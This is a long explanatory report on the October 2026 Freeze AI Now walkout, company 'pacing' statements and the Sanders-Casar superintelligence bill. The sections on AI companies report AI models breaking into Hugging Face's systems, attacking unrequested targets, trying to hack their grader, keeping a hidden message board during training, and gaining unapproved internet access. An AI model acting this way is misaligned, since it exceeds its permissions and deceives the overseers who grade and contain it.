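# How lawmakers and AI companies responded to the October 2026 Freeze AI Now protests

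## The October 20 walkout and what it demanded

On Tuesday, October 20, 2026, two weeks before the US midterm elections, students and activists across the United States walked out of class or held rallies to demand a halt to the development of artificial intelligence (AI). The organizers called the day the National Walkout to Freeze AI, with the slogan "Freeze AI Now". They wanted Congress to write rules for the technology, and some of them took the demand to the door of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. It is hard to establish who in Congress, the state governments and the AI companies responded, and whether the demand entered bills and election campaigns. Two senators and the heads of two leading AI companies had already warned about the pace or the dangers of AI development in September, so a sympathetic remark in late October may have had nothing to do with the walkout.

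### Irreplaceable and its partners

Irreplaceable, the advocacy group that organized the day, was founded in August 2026 by climate activists, leaders of civil rights organizations and national labor unions, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). Its executive director, Phil Aroneanu, spent two decades leading climate and democracy campaigns, according to Hill Heat's event announcement, *AI, Climate, and the Future of Work* (2026). Aroneanu co-founded the international climate campaign group 350.org and has also worked at the American Civil Liberties Union.

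Irreplaceable lists three goals on its home page: "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown". A say means that ordinary Americans decide how and where AI gets used. A stake means an economy that works for everyone, not only for AI companies and their executives. A slowdown, the only goal that bears directly on a freeze, means preventing the development of AI systems that pose an existential risk, which is the danger that a technology could wipe out humanity or permanently wreck its future.

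Most of the partners came from outside AI policy. Irreplaceable's web page for the day, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, listed 18 partner organizations by October 14 and 22 by October 16. They included National Nurses United, a union of registered nurses, and Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. The Sunrise Movement (young climate activists), Food & Water Watch, Climate Defenders and the Campus Climate Network joined from the environmental movement. Other partners were Gen-Z for Change and Voters of Tomorrow, which organize young people, the Women's March, and New York Communities for Change. Stop the AI Race was the only partner with "AI" in its name, and one of its organizers, Max Blair, spoke at the San Francisco rally.

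The complaints were as varied as the membership. Irreplaceable told readers that they should not have to give up careers, backyards, privacy or lives for AI profits, and accused the companies of stealing people's work and wrecking the climate. The same page quoted AI researchers who think the technology might kill everyone. People who object to a data center next door and people who fear human extinction can both carry a "Freeze AI Now" sign, but they might want quite different things to stop.

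### The wording of the demand

Irreplaceable put the slogan at the top of the walkout page and gave one reason for it, that the people rather than the chief executives of big technology companies should determine the future of AI. The slogan does not specify what activity would stop, who would have to stop it, how long the stop would last or what would end it, all of which a freeze policy would need to settle. The page also linked to a petition under the words "Sign the demand", which may give more detail. Local organizers and reporters filled in the terms in different ways.

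A freeze on "AI development", read literally, would cover both the training of frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, and a small firm's work on software that reads X-rays. Irreplaceable's standing aims are much narrower. The slowdown it seeks applies to systems that pose existential risks, and on its careers page it speaks of preventing superintelligence, AI that would outperform humans at virtually all intellectual tasks, where it poses such risks. A law against superintelligence could leave most of today's AI work alone. One sign outside OpenAI read "Water For People, Not Data Centers", which points to a data-center moratorium. That temporary ban on building data centers would leave companies free to train new models in existing ones.

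The organizers were hardly more definite about who would have to stop. *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026), a Boston 25 News report from two days before the walkout, describes the demand as a "national" freeze, which would presumably cover only companies in the United States. That wording leaves open whether Congress would impose the freeze by law or the companies would stop voluntarily. KQED describes a pause so that the public and Congress can set guardrails for developing and using AI. In this version, Congress would help write rules during the pause but would not necessarily order it.

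None of these versions contains a date or a number of months. *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026), the sign-up form for an October 13 workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), comes closest to an end condition. It invited people to help organize a walkout for a pause that would last until a plan exists for safety, public oversight and shared benefits. The form does not specify who would write the plan or who would judge whether it was good enough. A plan is also much less than a law, so a White House strategy paper might conceivably end the pause under the MIT wording, while under KQED's the pause would presumably last until Congress had acted, which could take years. The MIT wording came from a local invitation, and there is no sign that the national group adopted it.

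The only demand that can safely be attributed to the walkout as a whole is a halt to AI development in the United States until the public and Congress have set rules. That demand leaves open what the halt would cover, who would enforce it, how long it would last and what test would end it. The walkout page did quote Senator Bernie Sanders from the announcement of a more definite proposal, a bill introduced with Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. But the call at the top of the page did not mention that bill.

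Some participants seem to have wanted less than a freeze. According to News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026), the students who walked out were calling for stronger regulation. Ryan Dolinsky, a senior studying math and computer science at the State University of New York (SUNY) at Purchase, worried that AI would replace entry-level jobs for graduates. Zoe Marks, another senior there, thought that people were losing the ability to read and write. Neither concern requires a halt to development, and rules about hiring or classrooms would address them more directly. Some responses are therefore hard to classify, because a senator who supports stronger rules agrees with the students as News 12 describes them but has not endorsed a freeze.

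### The nuclear freeze as a model

The slogan echoes the campaign for a nuclear freeze. Irreplaceable reminded readers that a million people filled Central Park in New York on June 12, 1982, to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons, and told them that it was now their turn. In *Freeze AI!*, an essay published in *The Nation* on September 25, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) makes the case at greater length, arguing that opponents of the AI companies don't need to invent a strategy because the nuclear freeze movement already had one that worked. Lovely sympathizes with the movement and was the other speaker billed for Aroneanu's New York event two days earlier.

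According to Lovely, the nuclear freeze movement began in 1980 with a rather dry four-page paper by Randall Forsberg, a defense analyst and doctoral student at MIT. "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the vehicles that deliver them. Forsberg thought most of the public had stayed away from earlier campaigns because each opposed a single weapon, which led to technical and numerical arguments, and because they asked one country to act alone. She expected a freeze on all nuclear weapons by both countries to be popular because it avoided both problems.

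The freeze first went to voters that same year, when Randy Kehler, who had resisted the Vietnam draft, and other peace activists put a proposition on the ballot in three state Senate districts in western Massachusetts. It won 59 percent of the vote in districts that Ronald Reagan carried. Later propositions went before about a third of the American electorate and passed almost everywhere. The march to Central Park came just over two years after Forsberg's call. Lovely emphasizes the breadth of the coalition, which included mainstream Democrats, radical pacifists, retired admirals, labor unions and advocates of a balanced budget. Following the historian Henry Maar, Lovely considers religious groups, especially the Catholic bishops, the movement's most important backers.

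"Freeze AI Now" is as easy to grasp as Forsberg's proposal, and nobody needs a technical degree to have an opinion on it. But Forsberg called for a freeze on testing, production and deployment, which are activities a government can list and, with some effort, check. The AI demand doesn't list the activities that would stop. Forsberg's freeze was also bilateral, so supporters could answer the charge that they would disarm their own country while its rival kept building. A national freeze on AI invites the same charge about China, and the slogan doesn't address it. Organizers could make the American halt depend on a Chinese one, but the demand would then be slower and more conditional than "now" implies.

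The coalition is also narrower so far than the one behind the nuclear freeze. None of the 22 partners has a name that identifies it as a church or religious body, and many are progressive campaign groups. Unlike the walkout, the nuclear freeze campaign also put its question on ballots, so politicians could look up how many of their constituents had voted for it.

Irreplaceable also claims that after the 1982 rally, Washington and Moscow "stepped back from the brink". The page relies only on the order of the two events to link them. The two governments never adopted the freeze as Forsberg had drafted it, and any credit the movement deserves for later arms control would have to be shown separately. Likewise, the timing of anything Congress or an AI company did in the weeks after October 20 does not by itself show that the walkout caused it.

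### A timetable that runs to 2030

Despite the "now" in the slogan, Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets out a schedule that runs to 2030. In 2026 the group plans to build its base by turning anger about data centers, electric bills, layoffs and AI's effects on children into political power. In 2027 it plans to bring workers, parents, teachers, nurses and faith leaders together with established organizations to develop a shared federal agenda. In 2028, a presidential election year, it will press every politician to endorse the say, the stake and the slowdown. In 2029 it will push a new president and Congress to pass federal legislation within their first hundred days. It expects binding regulations to be on the books by January 1, 2030, including "a legal wall" against developing AI that puts humans and the planet at risk.

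The word "freeze" does not appear in the plan. The group may have written the plan before settling on the slogan, or it may see the slogan mainly as a way to recruit people during the year of base-building. Hill Heat advertised the September 23 conversation as one about policy "on a 2029 horizon", so the group had not dropped the long timetable by the fall.

Irreplaceable had not set the midterms as its deadline for legislation, and it means to demand an answer from every candidate in the 2028 election. A lack of legislation in the fall of 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the campaign had failed. The plan's aim for 2026 was to bring "millions of people into the fight", and the size of the crowds is a better test of that. The immediate responses still matter, because people who walk out of class under a banner with "now" on it are entitled to ask what happened next.

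### Places and turnout

KQED reported rallies at 50 places around the country, among them Los Angeles, New York and somewhere in Florida. The figure combines cities and campuses, so it is a count of sites, not cities. KQED doesn't give a source for it. It probably came from Irreplaceable, since a station reporting from one rally could not easily have counted the others.

An earlier version of Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, updated on October 16, listed 22 sites in 12 states and Washington, DC. Nineteen were campuses, and the other three were community walkouts in New Orleans, Portland (Maine) and Leesburg (Georgia). The sites were in 19 cities and towns, since some cities had more than one campus on the list. Five were campuses in and around Boston, but these may have produced only one crowd, because Boston 25 News reported that students from the area's universities were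 expected at a single rally outside the Massachusetts State House.

The list was also provisional. Every entry was still marked "Details coming soon", and all 22 shared one sign-up link. It included no sites in California, New York or Florida, where, according to KQED, rallies took place four days later. The page invited readers to host walkouts, so it is quite possible that the number of sites grew from 22 to about 50.

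Reporters gave few attendance counts, and those were low. KQED saw about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. News 12 reported dozens of students at SUNY Purchase, north of New York City, and an uncounted walkout at Fordham University. The Boston rally, scheduled for 1 to 3 p.m., may have been larger. Its local sponsor, the Massachusetts AI Action Network, expected professors, workers and students from seven universities, including Harvard and Tufts, but the advance report contains no attendance estimate.

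If all 50 sites had drawn a crowd like the one in San Francisco, the national total would have been around 1,200. This is only an illustration, because two counts cannot represent 50 sites and one big rally would change the total considerably. But these figures rule out a total in the millions or anywhere near the size of the Central Park crowd. Officials could probably ignore the walkout with few consequences, so their silence does not necessarily indicate hostility.

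It is not clear which protests belong in the count. On the same day, students at San Diego State University demonstrated against OpenAI, calling on the California State University system to cancel its three-year, $39 million contract with the company (Hyson, 2026, *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI*). The protest had the same date and target as the San Francisco rally but a different demand, because a university can drop a contract while OpenAI goes on developing AI. San Diego State was not on the October 16 list, but neither was SUNY Purchase, so its absence does little to settle whether its protest should be counted.

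### Direct responses, earlier positions and coincident actions

In the San Diego case, if the university system had cancelled the contract a week later, it would have been unclear whether it was responding to Freeze AI Now. The same problem affects every response to the walkout, so it helps to distinguish three categories.

A direct response is a statement or act by an official or company that names the October 20 walkout or answers the people who took part. It can be critical. A company spokesperson telling reporters that the protesters were mistaken would count, as would a senator speaking at one of the rallies.

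An earlier position is one that somebody had already taken before October 20. The best examples are on the walkout page, where Irreplaceable used them as advertising. Sanders said on September 3 that it was irresponsible for society to let the companies make their products even more advanced, and Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut said on September 9 that companies were in a blind race to build "a death machine". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote on September 12 that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models improve. Sam Altman of OpenAI warned on September 14 that humanity could lose control of the future to AI, though the quoted warning did not include a call for a slowdown. None of the four was responding to the walkout. If one of them repeated the same view in November, it would still be an earlier position unless the speaker mentioned the protest,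 in which case the statement would count as a direct response.

A coincident action fits the demand and occurs in the same weeks as the walkout, but nobody involved has linked the two. For example, a legislator may file an AI bill in late October after months of drafting, or a company may delay a model because its security is not ready. The imagined cancellation in San Diego would also count, unless someone at the university system mentioned the walkout.

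These categories sort responses by what people said and when, not by influence. A legislative aide might have changed a draft after watching a rally and told no one, so the change would look like a coincidence. A governor might praise the students and then do nothing. The bar for a direct response is high because events in September had already given lawmakers and AI companies plenty to react to. All seven statements on the walkout page date from September 3 to September 14. They include one by Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of racing toward superintelligence, and one by Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher still at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Irreplaceable based its case for the walkout on those warnings. A member of Congress who called for a pause in late October could have been reacting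 to the same warnings without knowing about the walkout.

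## How AI companies answered protests and calls to pause before October 20

For more than a year before the walkout, protesters had been asking AI companies to pause, and the companies rarely answered them. Company leaders began to talk about slowing down, briefly in July and at length in September. But when Dario Amodei of Anthropic explained this change of mind, he cited the speed of AI research and an incident in which OpenAI's models attacked another company's systems, not the protests.

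### A promise to stop if everyone else stops

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, reportedly said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that he was open to a conditional pause. In a conditional pause, a company promises to stop developing its most advanced models if its competitors stop too. The account comes from Stop the AI Race, a protest group that later became a partner in the October walkout. SFist, a San Francisco news site, repeated it in March. The protest group also reported that Amodei had promised at Davos to "figure something out" if only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were in the race.

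Stop the AI Race had some reason to be pleased. The main demand of its September 2025 protest at Google DeepMind was a conditional pause, and four months later the head of the company was willing to consider one. He did not promise a pause, however, and it is unclear whether the protest influenced him. Amodei's remark was about a hypothetical race between only two companies.

The group planned to take the demand to San Francisco on Saturday, March 21, by marching from Anthropic's headquarters to OpenAI's and then to the offices of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It wanted every chief executive to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other laboratory did the same. SFist published its report before the march, so the report includes no head count or replies from the companies. SFist pointed out that the organizers had not explained what a pause should accomplish, and that getting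 every Chinese company to agree seemed impossible.

Even if all the chief executives had promised, as demanded, to stop if all the others stopped, none would have had to go first, so they could all have kept racing without breaking their word. To produce a pause, the promises would have needed a common start date or a triggering event, and a way for each company to check on the others. But a chief executive who had made the promise publicly could no longer have cited the other companies as a reason to refuse a pause once they had agreed to one.

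The organizers complained that the companies were weakening their existing promises. They said that in February Anthropic had "quietly dropped" a commitment to pause if its own AI became too dangerous. Under that commitment, Anthropic would have paused based on what its models could do, even if its rivals continued. The organizers also accused OpenAI of weakening its safety commitments while it restructured into a for-profit corporation.

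### The summer protests

Reported crowd sizes for another march, on July 11, ranged from 100 to 400 people. Even the lower figure is about four times the two dozen protesters KQED saw outside OpenAI on October 20. Reporters asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for comment, and all three declined.

On Monday, August 10, more than 30 students occupied the lobby of the Washington building that houses OpenAI's lobbying office, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026). They unfurled a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future" and held up signs accusing OpenAI of buying their senators. After two hours, police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry. The organizers included the Sunrise Movement, which later joined the October walkout, and QuitGPT, a group opposed to AI.

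Common Dreams (2026) reported that the occupation was part of a series of actions in more than 20 states calling on elected officials to "Dump Big Tech", and that much of the anger concerned the industry's election spending. The occupiers were not demanding a pause. OpenAI could have met their demand in full by closing its lobbying office and still gone on training models as before. Common Dreams reported no reply from the company.

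Four days later, a national campaign against AI expansion reached OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle. *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue* (Bishop, 2026) describes demonstrators in hot pink "AI agent" vests who carried balloons into the lobby and sang "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI". An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself. The joke presumably referred to the OpenAI agents that had attacked outside targets that summer. The number of participants is unclear, and no response from OpenAI is known.

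In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic asking them to halt development. No public reply from any of the three has turned up. If they did not answer a senator, they seemed unlikely to answer students in October. Sanders soon went further with the Casar bill.

### Pressure from inside the companies

AI company leaders were more receptive to their own employees. In late July, more than 1,000 staff members of leading AI companies published an open letter about the pace of development, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. Amodei signed it, as did Meta executives and OpenAI researchers. The signatories wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks and strengthen oversight. Altman, who was meeting officials in Washington that week, also expressed support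 for "pacing", the word that dominated the companies' statements in September.

The signatories asked for less than press coverage of the letter suggested. The think tank IFP says over 1,300 people signed it, and describes it as a call for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Automated AI research means using AI systems to develop their own successors. The signatories wanted the capacity to slow this research, but did not yet ask anyone to slow it.

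The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, as Amodei calls it, strengthened the case for slowing AI development by providing a fairly concrete example of loss of control, which might have seemed a distant possibility before. During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, an August newsletter post by thezvi, adds that the models had for months shared what amounted to a message board during training, and that OpenAI discovered it only after the break-in.

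On August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported that month in an article about the company's plan to rewrite its safety rules. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which a model receives rewards for success at a task. The most likely reason for the pause is the Hugging Face incident. Nothing connects the pause with the occupation in Washington eight days earlier.

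Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8 with a public post that had 172 million views by the following week, according to Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. Within days, Altman told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI was open to slowing its development, perhaps together with other laboratories, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026), which cites a Bloomberg report. OpenAI also delayed the launch of its Astra model that week to strengthen its safeguards, according to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Delaying the launch of a finished model does not necessarily slow development of the next one.

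### Amodei's plan for pacing

On September 12, Amodei published the fullest statement by any company leader, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and emphasized that other companies, including Anthropic, had had similar but milder incidents.

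When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, Amodei saw little sense in it, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of the time. Trying to do so was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he thought, models could act, deceive and cheat well enough to be worth studying. An extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. This explains what a pause would be for, which SFist thought the March organizers had left open.

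The plan has three steps. Under "embedded evaluators", every frontier company would give a team of outsiders the same kind of access as employees. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Anthropic immediately committed to this and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. Under "democratic coordination", frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Under "global coordination", democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify the other side's compliance.

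The evaluators were the only commitment. Once a company has promised to slow down, evaluators can check whether it is keeping that promise, but they do not slow development by themselves. The limits on speed would come from coordination between companies, and Amodei wrote that some forms of it were legally challenging and would need government support. The legal obstacle is presumably antitrust law, since an agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly can resemble a cartel.

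*The Race to What?*, a critical newsletter essay (Bauschard, 2026), reports that Amodei attached another condition: AI development in democracies can slow only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If that lead is nine months, American companies could delay by nine months in total, not nine months every year. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, so unless the lead is already that long, the plan requires either a longer lead or an agreement with Beijing.

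According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), Amodei asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's remote use of data centers abroad. He included these requests in an essay about slowing down because holding China back would lengthen the lead and so give American companies more room to slow down. Unfortunately, it would also make China less inclined to cooperate, and China's commerce ministry had already denounced the essay by Monday. The measures that help American companies coordinate may therefore make global coordination harder, and Amodei needs at least one of these two kinds of coordination to work.

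### Altman's version

Musk responded to the essay on X with "Dario is right", as Gibson reports, but did not announce any change at xAI. Altman responded at greater length on Sunday, September 13, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), a Bloomberg story. He accepted that shifting focus to safety would have drawbacks but thought it was worth doing. On Monday, September 14, he added the warning about losing control that Irreplaceable later put on its walkout page. A report on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网's *OpenAI CEO详谈放慢AI发展脚步原因* (2026), dates the pacing remarks to Monday too, but the Bloomberg story was online before dawn that day in the United States, so Sunday must be right.

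Altman was blunter than Amodei about the limits of pacing. According to 凤凰网, he said that pacing did not mean stopping, and that progress had been fast and would remain so. He said competitive pressure on the United States did not excuse recklessness or letting the models' abilities advance faster than the means of aligning and monitoring them. OpenAI, too, would give independent evaluators employee-like access, he said. He wanted the government to help with international coordination but thought the companies should first do what they could themselves.

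According to Bloomberg's account, as summarized in 凤凰网's *奥特曼：控制AI开发不等于停止 美国竞争压力再大也不能鲁莽行事* (2026), Altman also repeated OpenAI's support for a federal framework of AI regulation and confirmed that the company would not list its shares in 2026. Investors sold in response to the talk of slowing down, and on Monday shares in SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell 13 percent in Tokyo. The plan to slow down needed government support, but President Donald Trump insisted that slowing down was unnecessary and would endanger the American lead.

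By mid-September, the heads of three of the companies that protesters had targeted in San Francisco in March had said they favored going more slowly. None of these statements was the promise that Stop the AI Race had asked for. Altman's remark to staff about slowing down alongside other laboratories came closest, but it only expressed openness to the idea, as Hassabis had already done in January.

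### OpenAI stops for eleven days

On September 20, a week after Altman's posts, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The pause lasted until October 1 and was broader than the one in August, which covered only reinforcement learning training. OpenAI described the September pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November.

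For those eleven days, OpenAI came closer to a freeze than any company had in response to a protest. But a containment failure prompted the pause, which covered only OpenAI's strongest models. OpenAI did not need agreement from the public, Congress or anyone else outside the company to resume work. The pause ended almost three weeks before the walkout.

OpenAI twice halted part of its most important work without waiting for Anthropic, Google or anyone in China to do the same, which matters for the argument about whether a company can stop alone. A frontier company can evidently do this for a week or two to fix a specific problem. The pauses do not show whether it could do so for a year, the sort of period Amodei had in mind, or until Congress has written rules, which might take longer.

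### The argument over stopping alone

The companies argue, roughly, that if one of them stops, its rivals will carry on and the dangerous systems will arrive at nearly the same time anyway. They say the company that stopped would lose its customers and its influence over how the technology develops, and its replacements may well be less careful. Amodei applies the same reasoning to countries, writing that a refusal to build AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". By November he was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

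Competition from American rivals and competition from China have different remedies. Stop the AI Race designed its demand to address the first, and in principle both. It asked Anthropic to promise to stop if OpenAI and everyone else did, so Anthropic would not have to stop while OpenAI raced ahead. A chief executive who believes that competition is the only obstacle should find this easy to sign. A law that stopped every American company at once would also remove the obstacle of domestic competition, and more reliably than promises would. So the argument that a company should not stop alone because of its American rivals is not an argument against a freeze imposed by Congress.

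The companies have a stronger argument when it comes to China. Bauschard, who criticizes Amodei's argument, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he complains that Amodei never explains what a Chinese lead would consist of. Even with a better model, a country that wants more drones still has to find the minerals, build the factories and train the engineers, and a lead in one field may disappear with the next release. Bauschard also finds a contradiction in the essay. When Amodei discusses safety, he says advanced AI might escape human control, but when he discusses China, he treats the same systems as obedient weapons of the state that owns them.

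This objection has some force, though perhaps less than Bauschard thinks. Amodei did say that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks too, and that they could dominate democracies militarily if they happened to avoid those risks. It is consistent to fear both outcomes. But the objection does show that if uncontrollable AI is the more likely outcome, the lead Amodei wants to protect is worth much less.

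Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replies more directly in a December post, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland argues that making superintelligence safe would require a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary in any case. In Lifland's view, the United States should therefore pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate hard. American developers should resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

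On this view, an American pause is an opening offer that the United States can withdraw, though it would lose some of its lead during the negotiations. Amodei would keep the lead and use it as leverage, while Lifland would give up some of it to make the offer believable. Which of them is right depends largely on how Beijing would interpret an American pause. China's angry reaction to Amodei's essay is poor evidence of that, because the slowdown it was reacting to came with a request for tighter chip controls.

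### A company's own pacing and a freeze imposed by law

Amodei's pacing and the protesters' freeze would both slow AI down, but only the freeze would require anything to stop. Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so a company could keep its commitment to pacing for years while training a more capable model every few months. A freeze would make even a company with excellent safety practices wait.

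A voluntary slowdown and one required by law also differ in who can end them. OpenAI decided when its September pause began and ended, and if the organizers of the March protest are right, Anthropic withdrew its earlier commitment to pause without needing anyone's permission. A company can't repeal a law, but it can lobby against one. Common Dreams, a progressive outlet critical of OpenAI, reported that the company's lobbyists had pushed to bar states from writing their own AI regulations. Such a ban is compatible with Altman's support for a federal framework, but it would leave very little regulation in force if Congress failed to pass one.

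Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the evaluators can make voluntary pacing credible, as they are supposed to. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf points out that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose enormous fines, while evaluators invited by a company have no such power. Karpf also argues that if evaluators earn a fraction of what the company's employees beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there, and if they earn the same, the money will have to come from funders with a stake in the company's success. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

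Karpf's criticism applies more to what Anthropic did on its own than to what it asked for, because Amodei also wanted governments to require evaluators at other frontier companies. So he supported legal requirements, but for inspection rather than the halt the protesters wanted.

A law would also make the antitrust problem less pressing. Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may need an exemption from competition law, and outsiders have good reason to wonder what else those companies will agree on. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), published two weeks before the walkout, calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Companies that obey a common legal limit don't need an agreement with one another. The limit would also bind any company that had refused to join a voluntary scheme. Without it, a single holdout could give all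 the others a reason to speed up again.

One clear advantage of voluntary pacing is that it can start immediately. OpenAI stopped work on its strongest models in September, while the freeze was still a slogan, and no bill could have moved as quickly. But by October 20, AI companies routinely supported pacing. It would have been new for a company to set a date to stop training or to endorse a law requiring it to stop.

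## Pause proposals in Congress before the walkout

Congress was already arguing about whether to pause AI development when the students walked out. The argument grew much more intense after September 8, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In a public post, Coxon warned of human extinction and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of irresponsibility, according to the September newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. On September 9, Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, made the remark about a "death machine" that Irreplaceable later used to promote the walkout.

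Other current and former employees of the two companies spoke out over the same days, and members of both parties reacted within a week, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Representatives Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, were founding a caucus to start work on a federal framework for AI, though its main interest is small AI businesses. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, privately suggested that party leaders set up a bipartisan select committee on AI if Democrats won the House in November. Sponsors of existing safety bills began promoting them again.

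None of these efforts would have stopped anyone from developing AI. On September 3, five days before Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill that would have done so.

### When Sanders and Casar introduced their bill

News reports give two dates for the introduction of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says Sanders introduced it on September 3. But that day's press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, calls the legislation "forthcoming", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the full text was not yet out.

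The sponsors unveiled the text on Wednesday, September 23, giving it first to the Associated Press. The AP story, Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), also ran on the website of PBS News (2026). That afternoon, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described the proposal, which later became S. 5493, as still unnumbered. September 23 is therefore a better date for the introduction than September 3, the date of the announcement.

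For almost three weeks, people argued about a bill they could not read. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI companies, opposed it the day it was announced. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he wrote that the country certainly needed an AI agency and might need a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, but that a permanent ban by one country went too far.

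### What the bill would ban

The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause, and the two cover different systems. The ban applies to superintelligence, which *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, defines in two ways. A system counts if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

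The words "match" and "broad range" set the bar well below what superintelligence usually means. A model only as good as a person at a few dozen kinds of office work might qualify. The bill text may set a higher bar than the summary. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the text as covering a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks.

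The ban also covers systems that only show signs of becoming superintelligent. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, quotes the relevant clauses. They apply to any "precursor" trait, meaning one that might lead to superintelligence, and the bill lists six. Two are the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development and the capacity to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call adds the capacities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which Sanders's office mentioned on September 3. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, even if a company used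 it only internally.

As Reason points out, the sponsors said in September that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. By their own account, the bill would outlaw systems that the leading laboratories already have. The sponsors might reply that the new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company could presumably make a banned model legal by removing them. That seems feasible for some capabilities but is much harder for AI research, because a model that is good at programming and running experiments is likely to speed up AI research too. The permanent ban might therefore affect the companies more than the temporary pause would, even though the bill's title mentions only superintelligence.

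Under the bill, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the punishment for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the summary calls "the corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution. According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so they might apply to an executive who suspected that a model could automate research and trained it anyway.

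### What the bill would pause, and until when

The pause applies to advanced AI systems. According to Stan, the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines these as systems whose training took 10^25 or more operations. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers, and the total roughly measures the computing power used to train a model. Frontier models probably passed that level some years ago, so the pause would apply to all the leading laboratories and most likely to some smaller ones. It would not apply to the great majority of companies that use AI or train modest models of their own. Casar emphasized that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs.

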